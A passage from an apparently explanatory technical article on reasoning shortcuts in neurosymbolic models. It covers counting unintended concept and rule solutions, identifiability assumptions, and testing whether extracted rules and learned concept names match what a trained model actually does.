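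In the second row, the extractor reads every image correctly, and the printed rule, "first and not second", is short and is exactly the rule the model runs. A reader who did not already know the task would have no reason to distrust it. But the rule is wrong for one of the four possible pairs, and more images of the other three would not rule it out. If (1, 1) were the missing pair instead, OR would fit the training data as well as XOR when the images are read correctly.

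The subtraction shortcut in MNIST-SumParity is the same failure on a larger scale, because replacing each digit with its parity turns the missing even-odd pairs into the pair (0, 1).

### The counting formula

Bortolotti and colleagues turn this exercise into a formula. The number of joint reasoning shortcuts is

Σ₍α,β₎ 1[β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in supp(G)] − C[G]

The sum runs over all *deterministic* pairs, in which α maps each g to one c and β maps each c to one answer. The bracket equals 1 if the pair gives the right answer for every combination in the training data, and 0 otherwise. C[G] is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. For the two bits, the result is 2 − 2 = 0 with complete data and 4 − 2 = 2 with (0, 1) missing. If people fix the rule, the sum runs over α alone and the subtracted term is 1, which counts the identity.

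The paper computes the subtracted term by multiplying the number of ways to rename each concept's values by the number of ways to reorder concepts that have equally many values. For two bits, that gives 2! × 2! × 2! = 8. These 8 include solutions that swap 0 and 1 in the first image only, which an extractor shared by both images cannot learn. Subtracting 8 from the 2 solutions that fit would leave −6, so the subtracted term must count only intended solutions from the same family of extractors as the total.

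For MNIST-SumParity, Bortolotti and colleagues report counts for smaller versions of the task with only the first few digits.

| Number of digit values | Shortcuts, rule given | Joint shortcuts, rule learned | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | about 111,000 | about 127 |
| 6 | about 2,980 | about 4 × 10¹¹ | about 17,400 |
| 8 | about 262,000 | about 5 × 10²⁰ | about 4.2 million |

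The paper's main text compares "exactly 64" shortcuts with about 100,000 joint ones, matching the row for four digit values (0 to 3). A hand count shows why the number of shortcuts is 63 rather than 64. Under a written parity rule, an extractor must either preserve the parity of every digit or reverse it for every digit. Each digit has two possible symbols in either case, which makes 2⁴ + 2⁴ = 32 readings, or 64 if the model may also report the two digits in reverse order. One of the 64 is correct, leaving 63 shortcuts, of which 15 only rename or reorder the digits and 48 merge some of them. The same calculation for all ten digits gives about 39 million readings.

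The much larger numbers for learned rules come mostly from table cells that the model never uses. An extractor that merges 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 produces only two symbols, so it uses only 4 of the table's 16 cells. The other 12 can hold any value, so each such extractor fits with 2¹² = 4,096 different tables. The last column counts tables that differ only in unused cells as one, which reduces the count for four digits from about 111,000 to about 127.

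The last column is the better guide to the model's behaviour, because unused cells never affect the model's own answers. The larger count matters when people read the table or change concepts by hand. Somebody who prints the table sees 12 arbitrary entries next to the 4 that the model uses, and somebody who sets a concept to an unused symbol gets an arbitrary answer.

All of these figures hold only if the model processes the two digits separately, and those for the hardest cases are approximate. They also don't give the probability that a model will learn a shortcut, because gradient descent does not pick among the fitting solutions at random. A task with 100 shortcuts may be no safer than one with 100,000, but a task with zero has no unintended solution for the model to learn.

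### What a count of zero guarantees

Counting covers only deterministic solutions, but a trained network usually spreads probability over several concept values. The identifiability theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues covers these networks too. If a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that attains the maximum likelihood, and so fits the data distribution as well as any model can, has the intended semantics. The theorem rests on three assumptions, some easier to accept than others.

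*Invertibility* requires each input to show its concepts unambiguously. Cleanly written digits nearly satisfy this, though some people write a 4 that looks like a 9. Marconato and colleagues consider the assumption satisfied for BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images. That seems too lenient, because a parked van can hide a pedestrian, and then no extractor could recover the true value of "pedestrian" from the pixels.

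*Deterministic knowledge* requires each combination of concepts to lead to one answer. Arithmetic satisfies this by definition, but medical diagnosis often does not, since two patients with the same recorded findings can have different diseases. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues explicitly state the related requirement that the labels depend on the input only through the listed concepts. If drivers in the training data stopped for roadblocks as well as red lights, and "roadblock" is not on the list, a model can improve its fit by treating roadblocks as red lights.

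*Extremality* is a condition on the inference layer. Take two concept values c and c′ that lead to different answers, and suppose the extractor divides its belief between them. The layer's highest answer probability must then be lower than the highest it gives for either value alone, or at least for the better of the two:

max_y β(λc + (1 − λ)c′)_y < max(max_y β(c)_y, max_y β(c′)_y) for 0 < λ < 1

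The proof needs this because an optimal model must give the right answer with probability 1. An extractor can fall short of a deterministic solution in two ways, and neither is optimal. It might read some images of g in a way that gives the right answer and others in a way that gives a wrong one. Or it might split its probability between the two readings on every image, and then extremality keeps the probability of the right answer below 1.

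DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Deep Symbolic Learning satisfy the condition because they average the answers over concept values. An equal mixture of an "odd" pair and an "even" pair gives each answer a probability of 0.5.

A concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and then computes the answer from them with a simple layer, may violate it. Suppose the layer gives three answers the scores 3, 0 and 2.9 for concept value c, and 0, 3 and 2.9 for c′. After a softmax, the top answer has probability 0.51 in both cases. An even mixture of c and c′ gives scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.9, which raises the third answer's probability to 0.67. The model is therefore more confident when it is unsure between c and c′ than when it is certain of either, and its top answer is one that neither value favours.

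It is hard to tell from the available evidence how much this matters in practice. Bortolotti and colleagues checked one bottleneck model trained on the sum task and found that 95 per cent of the relevant pairs of concept values satisfied the condition, while the rest violated it by less than 0.0014. But the sum task has no joint shortcuts, which makes it the easiest kind of case.

Maximum likelihood is a demanding condition, since real training stops short of a perfect fit to the whole distribution. Marconato and colleagues review a finite-data result by Kaifu Wang, Efi Tsamoura and Dan Roth for written rules and a single extractor that reads each of k inputs separately. The result applies if a pair of identical concept values always gives a different answer from a pair of any other value, as 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 do. Once label errors are small, concept errors then shrink at least in proportion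 to the k-th root of label errors. With two images, cutting the label error a hundredfold lowers the bound on concept error only tenfold. Parity fails the condition because any digit added to itself is even, so an extractor can misread every image and still get every label right. Comparing the answers for repeated concepts is therefore a quick test for tasks with a written rule, provided such pairs occur in the data.

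### Four causes, and where they enter the formula

Marconato and colleagues trace reasoning shortcuts to the rules, the coverage of the training data, the training objective and the family of extractors. Each corresponds to part of the counting formula, so its effect can be calculated.

**The rules** enter the count as β*. They allow more shortcuts when many concept combinations share an answer. In a simplified version of the driving task, the concepts are "green light", "red light" and "pedestrian", and the car may go only if the light is green, no red light shows and nobody is on the road. The other seven of the eight combinations mean "stop". An unrestricted extractor can read each of the seven as any of the seven, so 7⁷ = 823,543 readings fit the rule, and only one is correct. Some of the others treat pedestrians as red lights. A car using such a reading would obey the original rule perfectly,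 but under a new rule that lets ambulances pass red lights in an emergency, it could drive on with people in the road.

The count depends on **data coverage** through supp(G). If a sum task has only two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, 60 ways of reading the four digits give both sums correctly. For example, 4 can be read as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

Gaps in the data are more harmful when the model learns the rule. In the two-bit example, suppose the answer is the sum of the bits instead of their XOR, and (0, 1) is again left out. The sum is more informative than the XOR, so with a written addition rule only the correct reading fits, because 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2 settle both bits. A learned table still leaves the rule open, because the cell for the missing pair can hold 0, 1 or 2 under either reading. That gives six solutions, four of them joint shortcuts.

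**The training objective** determines what counts as a fit. The condition in the bracket requires only correct labels. Rewarding correct concepts on annotated images, or the ability to reconstruct the input from the concepts, adds conditions to the bracket, so fewer pairs satisfy it. Some joint shortcuts still satisfy both added conditions. In "first and not second", the extractor already reads every image correctly, so rewarding correct concepts does not rule out the shortcut.

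**The extractor family** determines which maps α the sum includes. If one network reads both bits at once, it can encode the four pairs in any way. The two-bit XOR task with complete data then has 168 fitting solutions, of which 8 have the intended semantics and 160 are joint shortcuts. With the shared extractor, the same task has 2 fitting solutions and no joint shortcuts.

When a model learns its rules as a free truth table and its extractor is unrestricted, the count of unintended solutions can never reach zero for two or more concepts. The extractor can scramble the combinations one-to-one, for instance by exchanging the codes for (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the table can unscramble them. Every answer is then right, but the first learned bit records whether the two true bits differ and so matches neither of them. Bortolotti and colleagues similarly conclude that all one-to-one scramblings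 remain when a model trains on several tasks at once, even if there are enough tasks to separate every combination. For two bits there are 24 such scramblings, of which 8 have the intended semantics. The theorem's guarantee therefore cannot apply to such a model unless its builders restrict the architecture or supply information about the concepts.

### Two checks to run before training

Counting by hand soon becomes impractical, but software can do it. *countrss*, part of the rsbench collection of benchmark tasks for studying reasoning shortcuts, treats the fitting condition as a logical formula. The formula can have one yes-or-no variable for each statement of the form "digit 3 becomes symbol 7" and more for the entries of a learned truth table. The tool counts the assignments of these variables that make the formula true, each of which is one solution that fits. Bortolotti and colleagues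 extended it to learned rules and, for the larger cases, used ApproxMC, which estimates the number of satisfying assignments without listing them.

An estimate is enough to show that a task is badly underdetermined, and it helps compare versions of a task before collecting data. Scale remains a problem. In the CLEVR version that Bortolotti and colleagues use, each object has 96 possible descriptions and each image contains two to four objects. A complete truth table would need about 86 million rows, and the formula would sum over every way of filling them.

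Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, check whether a task allows any unintended solutions, rather than how many. They treat the choice of symbols as a constraint satisfaction problem, a search for values that satisfy a list of conditions. A solver for answer set programming, a kind of logic programming suited to listing all solutions, then searches for mappings other than the intended one. If it finds none, the constraints determine the symbols. They prove that their algorithm is correct whenever it finishes, but also that the problem is coNP-complete. An unintended mapping is quick to verify once found, but as far as anyone knows, confirming that none exists can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the task.

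In their introductory example, four network outputs should stand for the digits 0 to 3. The constraints require the first and last outputs to add up to 3, and the middle two as well. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy this, because the constraints never connect the two pairs of outputs and cannot tell the members of a pair apart. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two mappings. (The paper's figure of four is correct only if several outputs may share a digit.)

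Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts never allows two concept values to be swapped, but that a task can rule out all such swaps and still have shortcuts. Suppose three symbols, 0, 1 and 2, must follow each other in a circle. Exchanging any two breaks the order, but moving all three along by one or two steps preserves it. A test for swaps misses both of these wrong mappings.

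By default, the analysis considers only one-to-one mappings, so it can miss mappings that merge concepts. Another of the paper's examples uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The intended mapping is the only one-to-one mapping that satisfies all four. But a network could also map 2 to 3, 3 to 2 and 4 to 3, which gives 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6 and merges the digits 2 and 4. Another mapping takes 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 2, which merges 1 and 3. The algorithm has a setting that includes such mappings, and a certificate against concept collapse requires it.

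The certificate has a more basic limit for models that learn their rules. Takemura and colleagues restrict it to systems with explicit constraints, so it checks α under a given β. The two-bit sum task with (0, 1) missing would pass, since the written addition rule leaves only one reading. But a model that learned its own addition table on the same data would still have the four joint shortcuts, so a pass under the written rule cannot replace a count that includes the rules.

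Both checks also require people to write down the intended concepts and the true rule, and to know which combinations occur in the training data. Generated benchmarks come with this information. For dashcam images, somebody has to annotate at least a sample, which may miss a rare combination that matters.

The result then depends on the vocabulary people chose. In MNIST-SumParity, a model with a written rule has about 39 million shortcuts if the intended concepts are the ten digits. If they are "odd" and "even" instead, the same images and labels become the two-bit XOR task, which has no joint shortcuts when all pairs are present and the model uses a shared extractor and two symbols. When a model learns its own vocabulary, people must propose a list of concepts before they can check the model's symbols, and a failed check may mean only that they proposed the wrong list.

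## Testing whether the extracted rule is the rule the model runs

Counting solutions before training shows which rules a model could learn. After training, people read a rule extracted from the model, but the model still makes the decisions, and the two may give different answers. Checking whether they agree is the easiest test of transparency because it needs neither annotated concepts nor the correct answers.

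### Running the rule on its own

The tester should use the version of the model that will make decisions, with its real threshold for accepting a score and with unrounded weights if it runs on them. The tester then writes the extracted rule as a separate program that receives only the concept values from the network, and runs the program and the model on inputs that training did not use. This gives the rule's fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the model, and its accuracy, the share on which it gives the correct answer. The tester needs both measures because a rule can be as accurate as the model and still often disagree with it. If each is right in 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases but they make their mistakes on different ones, they agree in only 80 per cent.

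Some models, such as the Deep Concept Reasoner, have no single rule to run. For these models, the tester can apply the combined list of rules from the training data to new inputs.

High overall fidelity can hide a serious mismatch between the extracted rule and the model. Suppose a school uses a model to decide whether an adult may collect a child. The learned rule has one slot for the relation between them, with a weight of 0.55 on "parent" and 0.45 on "guardian". A pair's score is the weight of its relation, and the model accepts any score above 0.4, so it accepts both parents and guardians. An extraction method that keeps only the strongest relation prints "may collect if parent". Of 10,000 pairs, 600 are linked through "parent", 400 through "guardian" and 9,000 through neither. The printed rule therefore agrees with the model on 96% of pairs, but it rejects all 400 guardians the model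 accepts.

| Printed rule | Agreement on all 10,000 pairs | Agreement on the 1,000 pairs the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may collect | 90% | 0% |
| Parent | 96% | 60% |
| Parent or guardian | 100% | 100% |

The printed rule has 96 per cent fidelity but is wrong about every guardian. Even a rule that never lets anyone collect a child reaches 90 per cent. The tester therefore needs a separate fidelity figure for each answer the model can give. This matters more when there are many classes, because one class may have no working rule at all. Baugh and colleagues report that their extraction process sometimes failed on multi-class classification of bird photographs.

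Tests should also report a separate figure for unusual inputs. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts rules from ordinary neural networks whose neurons output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Within certain regions of the input space, such a network reduces to a single weighted sum. The method works through the layers, lists these regions and writes a rule for each, such as "colour is red and size is big". If the inputs are categories, the complete list reproduces every output of the network. Because the list can be long, Lal and Mithal also tested a shorter one containing only the rules that apply to at least one training example. They compared it with a decision tree trained on the same data without access to the network.

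| Dataset | All rules | Rules kept | Fidelity of kept rules | Same, on the network's errors | Fidelity of separate tree | Same, on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 94.1% | 83.4% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 82.0% | 79.8% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 93.1% | 46.2% |

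Dropping 38 of the 280 rules for Nursery, a school admissions dataset, hardly affects overall fidelity, but the shorter list matches the network on only about half of the inputs that the network gets wrong. The dropped rules cover combinations absent from the training data, where the network probably also makes more mistakes. Somebody investigating a wrong decision would need those rules. The percentages for Nursery and the Cars dataset fit 17 out of 32 errors and 7 out of 13, so the samples are probably small and the size of the drop is uncertain.

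The separate tree is a useful baseline. It was built without information from the network, yet it agrees with the network on 98.4 per cent of the Nursery cases because both are usually right. The shorter rule list agrees on 98.5 per cent, barely more. Lal and Mithal conclude that people can safely prune these lists to make them easier to understand. Their figures support this for Adult Income, but not for Nursery or Cars.

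A test set contains few unusual inputs, so the tester has to add rare combinations of concepts, images on which the extractor is unsure, and inputs on which the model is known to fail. If there are few concepts, a computer can try every combination; twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million. Otherwise, the tester can only estimate how often the rule and the model disagree. If 3,000 test inputs reveal no disagreement, the true disagreement rate is below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for inputs that resemble the test set.

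### Soundness and completeness

Fidelity is a percentage measured on a sample. For rules about relations, researchers also use two stricter properties that must hold for every possible set of facts D. Let M(D) be the facts that the model predicts from D, and R(D) the facts that the extracted rules derive from D.

- The rules are *sound* for the model if R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every D, so they never derive a fact that the model does not predict.
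- The rules are *complete* for the model if M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every D, so every prediction has a rule behind it.

A rule is *faithful* if it is both sound and complete. In the school example, the rule "parent" is sound because the model accepts every parent, but incomplete because it leaves out the guardians.

*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) uses a diagnostic model to illustrate how extracted rules can be unsound or incomplete. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model predicts that Alice has flu. The rule "a patient has any disease that one of their symptoms indicates" is unsound because it also implies that Alice has tuberculosis, which the model does not predict. An incomplete rule set could leave the flu prediction unexplained.

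Other papers define these terms differently, which can mislead readers. *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022) extracts rules from a trained matrix of weights at 21 cut-offs between 0 and 1, then keeps those it calls sound, meaning rules whose conclusion is true in a large enough share of the cases that satisfy their conditions. This test compares the rule with the data, so a rule can pass even if the model does not use it.

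Asking people whether the rules look right has the same limitation. *DRUM* (2019), which introduced the rule learner of that name, had annotators read ranked lists of rules and mark the first wrong one, without knowing which system produced each list. Neural-LP ranked the false rule son(B, A) ← brother(B, A) highly. The paper attributes this to Neural-LP's design, which forces the second-ranked rule to share a condition with the top one. The false rule may therefore accurately describe what Neural-LP computes, so deleting it could make the list look more sensible but describe the model less accurately.

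### Why the printed rule departs from the model

The most obvious cause of a mismatch is a weight that never settles on one option. Johnson and colleagues found that GLIDR loses some performance when they extract a rule, and that the loss depends on how far the weights have converged. When they join several relations from a slot with OR, they take the strongest ones until the weights add up to a chosen total p. Their evaluation used p = 0.25, which would yield only "parent" for the school's slot. Including "guardian" would require p above 0.55, which could add relations that hardly matter to the rule in other slots. They tried several extraction methods, found that none was best for every rule, and suggest searching for a good extraction instead. The tester would then need fresh inputs to measure fidelity, because the search will have fitted the rule to the old ones.

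The rule a model runs depends on the threshold as well as the weights. With weights of 0.55 for parent and 0.45 for guardian, the school's model implements "parent or guardian" at a threshold of 0.4, "parent" at 0.5, and "parent and guardian" at 0.6, which only someone recorded as both can reach, with a score of 1. An extraction method that uses only the largest weight returns "parent" in all three cases. At 0.6 that rule is unsound because it accepts parents whom the model rejects.

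Models that add up scores cause a deeper problem, because extraction that scores each rule separately can miss how the scores combine. For each rule, DRUM adds up the scores of all matching paths through a knowledge graph. Wang and colleagues describe a DRUM model with a threshold of 1.5, in which each contact with a flu patient adds 1 to a person's flu score, so the model predicts flu only after at least two such contacts. The rule "contact with a flu patient means flu" has a score of 1. If the extraction method keeps only rules that score above the model's threshold, it outputs nothing. With a lower cut-off, it outputs the rule, which, unlike the model, predicts flu after a single contact.

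Wang and colleagues prove that the stricter cut-off always gives sound rules. They also prove that, for some DRUM models, no set of ordinary if-then rules is faithful, because such rules can express that a match exists but not how many there are. On 12 benchmark knowledge graphs and four thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.1, the sound rules accounted for less than 7 per cent of the model's predictions. In five of the 48 combinations they accounted for none. Every one of these rules was part of the model, but together they left most of its predictions unexplained. Overall fidelity could still be high, because the model and the rules both reject most possible facts.

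Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik showed in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022) that rules extracted from Neural-LP can be both unsound and incomplete. They criticize earlier work for claiming without justification that such rules "approximate" or "explain" the model.

GLIDR can depart from its printed rule even when every weight is exactly 0 or 1. It checks the conditions between pairs of variables separately and repeats the check until no more candidates drop out. Suppose a rule requires three people who follow one another in a closed loop, but the data contain only a ring of six. Each of the six follows someone and has a follower, so nobody drops out and GLIDR treats the condition as met. A symbolic solver finds no three people who form a loop. Johnson and colleagues note that GLIDR's reasoning can be exact for rules without loops, so it is particularly important to run rules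 with loops separately in a symbolic solver.

An extracted rule and the network can give different results when concept values are uncertain. Bizzaro and Daniele describe a network that multiplies truth values and chooses between concepts a and b with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If a has the value 0.7 and b is 0, the score is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which rounds to false. The extracted rule is "a", and 0.7 rounds to true. If the concept extractor had given a the value 1, the score would have been 0.6 and both results would have been true. A test on hand-set concept values of 0 and 1 would miss this mismatch, so the tester should feed the extractor's actual outputs to both the rule and the network.

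Pruning can also remove many effects that are small individually but matter together. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez break down FLARE's prediction that one person in a census dataset belongs to the lower income group. The score for that group is 2.85, of which 0.47 comes from 28 rules that hardly apply to the person, each with a degree of truth of 0.10 or less. Leaving these rules out of the printed explanation would not reverse this decision, but it could reverse a closer one.

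### How much rules lose when people run them

Bizzaro and Daniele measured the loss on a visual version of tic-tac-toe. Each board is a grid of nine handwritten digits, with 0 for X, 1 for O and 2 for an empty square, and the model predicts whether X has won. It learns to read the digits using only the correct answer to that question, without labels for the digits themselves. After training, the researchers named each of the network's outputs after the digit it responded to, then evaluated the extracted formula on its own. They trained each model 30 times and used the macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and gives every class equal weight.

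One competitor, the Differentiable Logic Network, learns which logical operation each of its nodes should perform. It averaged 0.96 in its soft form but 0.37 after discretization, a drop that the soft score did not reveal. A model that always predicts the more common outcome scores 0.39, so the discretized network was no better than that baseline. Bizzaro and Daniele's model, set up to learn an OR of ANDs, produced formulas that averaged 0.99. In 4 of the 30 runs it found exactly the right rule, a list of the eight ways to get three in a row.

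Scores dropped less on 12 ordinary tabular datasets, with ten runs each. The product-based network that trains with random binarization averaged 0.87, and its extracted rules averaged 0.84. Some individual datasets showed larger changes. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.74 on a chess dataset and rose from 0.69 to 0.75 on a bank marketing dataset, although the network's results varied widely on the latter. Rules that outperform their network may be worth using in its place, but they describe the network's behavior poorly.

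These comparisons measure accuracy before and after extraction. They don't measure fidelity, which is how often the rule and the model give the same output. A large fall in accuracy proves that the two disagree, but they can also disagree when their accuracy is equal, so testing fidelity requires comparing their outputs case by case.

### Designs in which the network is the formula

Some researchers reply that their designs leave no gap between the extracted rule and the one the model runs. The claim is strongest for Łukasiewicz networks, whose neurons can compute logical connectives exactly, but it depends on conditions that a tester can check. Leandro treats a network as crystallized when the squared distances between its weights and the nearest whole numbers add up to less than 0.001, and a final step rounds the weights. The guarantee applies only to the rounded network, so people must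 use that version. Every neuron's bias must also match an AND or an OR. A neuron with three inputs, all with weight 1, and a bias of −1 fails this condition, because an AND would need a bias of −2 and an OR a bias of 0. On yes-or-no inputs, this neuron outputs 1 when at least two of the three are true.

The closest formulas that Leandro's extraction procedure can find for this neuron are "(x AND y) OR z" and "(x OR y) AND z", or the same formulas with the inputs reordered. Each is wrong for one of the eight input combinations. The formula "(x AND y) OR ((x OR y) AND z)" matches the neuron exactly, including on graded values, but the procedure can't find it because it only builds formulas that use each input once.

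Bizzaro and Daniele's use of Gödel logic gives a broader guarantee that holds at every stage of training, but it did not always produce better rules. On the chess data, with 18 classes, their model scored 0.69, while the approximate rules extracted from the product-based network scored 0.74. On a letter recognition dataset with 26 classes, the scores were 0.77 and 0.80.

FLARE has no rounding gap either, because its rules are already discrete during training, but an exact description must include each rule's points and each class's starting score.

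Making relational rules exact usually means giving up some expressive power. Wang and colleagues built MMDRUM, a restricted version of DRUM that takes the largest score instead of adding scores up. It can't count paths, so the rules that score above its threshold are provably faithful. It also can't combine two separate links between the same pair, as in "a person is a citizen of a country if they were born there and live there". On 13 datasets, its F1 score was within two points of DRUM's on seven, nearly four points higher on one and lower on the other five, at worst 31.9 per cent against 85.4. Tena Cucala and colleagues also modified Neural-LP so that its rules are always sound and complete, and found comparable performance on several benchmarks.

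Another option is to keep the full model and extend the language of the rules. If a rule can require two people to be different, it can express "contact with two flu patients". Wang and colleagues prove that rules of this kind can describe any DRUM model faithfully, but the number of possible rules grows exponentially. For a single fixed dataset, they can extract rules that are sound on any dataset and cover every prediction on that one. Extraction took less than three minutes on each benchmark. If new facts are added, the model may make predictions that these rules don't cover.

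### Several formulas that fit the same data

More than one formula may have perfect fidelity on the available inputs. In the tic-tac-toe data, "X fills the top row" is equivalent to "X fills the top row and O does not fill the middle row", because no legal game ends with both players having three in a row. The two conditions differ only on impossible boards, but the rule can still receive such a board if the network misreads a digit or somebody changes a concept by hand.

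The problem is more common with equations, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Suppose a network predicts the energy needed to lift an object, and its builder wants to replace it with a formula. The correct formula is y = 9.8mh, where m is the mass and h the height. If every object in the data was lifted 2 metres, y = 19.6m and y = 4.9mh² fit just as well. For a 1-kilogram object, all three give 19.6 joules at 2 metres, but at 5 metres they give 49, 19.6 and 122.5. Symbolic regression tends to favour the shortest formula, which here is y = 19.6m and leaves out height.

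When measurements contain error, more candidate rules fit the data. If measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, data with x between 0 and 0.2 cannot distinguish y = x from y = sin x, because the two differ by at most 0.7 per cent in that range. But at x = 3 they give 3 and 0.14.

To choose between such formulas, the tester can list several that fit and look for inputs on which they differ most. Running the network on those inputs shows which formula, if any, describes it. That may not be the formula that describes the world, which the tester can check by taking a new measurement. For example, if the network gives 60 for a lift of 5 metres, none of the three formulas describes it at that height, even though all three matched it at 2 metres and 9.8mh is physically correct.

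## Testing whether learned concepts mean what their names say

A printed rule can agree with the running model on every input and still mislead readers, because the model may use a symbol for something other than what its printed name suggests. A fidelity test cannot detect this because it gives the rule and the model the same concept values, so an error in those values affects both equally. To check what the symbols mean, the tester has to compare them with the inputs, usually using annotations of what each image shows.

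### Naming the symbols after training

Testers usually name a model's learned symbols by measuring how often each symbol coincides with each true value in a set of annotated images. If symbol 7 is active for 96 of 100 images of a 3, and symbol 2 for 95 of 100 images of a 5, the obvious names are "3" and "5". When the counts are messier, two symbols may both match the same digit best, so the tester looks for the one-to-one assignment with the highest total agreement. Ten symbols can be assigned to ten digits in about 3.6 million ways, but the *Hungarian algorithm*, a standard method for such problems, finds the best assignment without trying them all. Bortolotti and colleagues use it with Pearson correlation as the measure of agreement.

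The tester can then use the match to translate the learned rule. If symbol 7 matches 3 and symbol 2 matches 5, an 8 in the model's table cell for symbols 7 and 2 means 3 + 5 = 8.

Using an algorithm to assign names to learned symbols works if the model has learned the true concepts and only their names or order differ. Marconato and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen by chance. The algorithm always returns the best available assignment, however poor, even if one symbol covers every image of a 0 or a 6. A list of names therefore means little unless the tester also reports how well they fit.

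Matching also fails when the model's learned concepts mix the true ones. In the two-bit example, a learned bit can record whether the two true bits differ. If all four pairs of true bits are equally common, that learned bit has a correlation of 0 with each true bit. The algorithm will pair it with whichever true bit is left over, and the learned bit will equal the true bit it is named after only half the time.

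A less serious problem arises when a model has more symbols than there are names for them. It might use one symbol for a 7 with a crossbar and another for a 7 without. If the tester matches symbols to names one-to-one, only one of these symbols can be named "7", and every image under the other counts as an error, even though both symbols are readable. The tester should allow two symbols to share a name in this case.

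If people wrote the rule, they have already fixed the names of its concepts, so the tester should not match learned concepts to names. If a model swapped "red light" and "pedestrian", for example, matching would hide the error, even though the written traffic rule would still receive the wrong values.

### Three scores

With the names in place, Bortolotti and colleagues compute three scores, each between 0 and 1:

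- *Concept F1* is the macro F1 score of the model's named concepts against the annotations.
- *Collapse* measures how far the model merges different true values into one symbol, so lower is better.
- *Rule F1* tests the learned rule separately from the extractor. The tester translates true concept values into the model's symbols, feeds them to the inference layer and compares its answers with the correct ones.

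The formula for collapse comes from Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, the paper that introduced rsbench:

collapse = 1 − p/m

Here p is the number of different values the model predicts on the test set, and m is the number of different values that occur in the annotations, the predictions or both.

In a bad case, a model reduces ten digits to two symbols, "odd" and "even", so its collapse is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

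To calculate concept F1, suppose the matching assigns the label "0" to the symbol for even digits and "1" to the symbol for odd digits. The model then labels every real 0 correctly, but only one in five of the images it labels "0" is a 0. Recall for the digit 0 is therefore 1 and precision is 0.2, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.2 × 1/(0.2 + 1) = 0.33. The digit 1 gets the same score, and the other eight digits get 0 because the model never predicts them. The average over all ten digits is 0.07.

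For rule F1, the tester looks up all 100 pairs of true digits in the learned table. The model uses only four of these cells, all of them correct. Training did not change the other 96, so about half of them will be correct by chance. That gives about 52 correct answers and a rule F1 of about 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Collapse is the easiest of these scores to misread, because a model can have a collapse of 0 and still get the concepts wrong. When a task has several yes-or-no concepts, rsbench treats each combination of them as a single value. Suppose all eight combinations of "green light", "red light" and "pedestrian" occur in the test set. A model that reports "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never reports "pedestrian", can produce only four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A model that swaps "red light" and "pedestrian" still produces all eight, so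 its collapse is 0. The scrambled bits also have a collapse of 0, because the four true pairs become four different codes.

The formula also counts a symbol as used even if it appears only once. A model could assign 9,992 of 10,000 images to two symbols, use each of the other eight for a single image, and get a collapse of 0. The score can also be too high when some values are missing from the test set. If the images show only the digits 0 to 4 and the model numbers its symbols 5 to 9, then m is 10, p is 5 and the collapse is 0.5, though the model has merged nothing. Naming the symbols before computing the score avoids this second error.

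### Six models on three tasks

Bortolotti and colleagues used these scores to find out whether models that learn their own symbols recover the intended ones. They trained six models, all without concept labels:

- DeepProbLog received the correct rule and learned only the concepts.
- A concept bottleneck model learned its concepts and a simple inference layer. On the digit tasks, this layer had a weight for each pair of digits.
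- A self-explainable neural network (SENN) used one network to predict concepts and another to score them, then combined the two. A third network tried to reconstruct the image from the concepts.
- Deep Symbolic Learning learned its concepts and a truth table.
- DPL* was a version of Deep Symbolic Learning that used probabilities in place of fuzzy logic.
- bears* trained several concept extractors around one learned truth table.

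Every model processed the digits or objects in an image separately. The figures below are averages over five training runs.

The first task, MNIST-Add, is the digit-sum task with every pair in the training data, so it shows what happens when the labels determine the symbols.

| MNIST-Add | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse | Rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | – |
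| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| SENN | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| DPL* | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| bears* | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

Two models recovered the complete addition table and nearly all the digits without being given digit labels or the rules of addition. The paper's text lists bears* as the only model with a concept F1 below 0.90, but its table also shows SENN at 0.80. SENN does not satisfy the identifiability theorem's assumptions, so its lower score does not contradict the theory.

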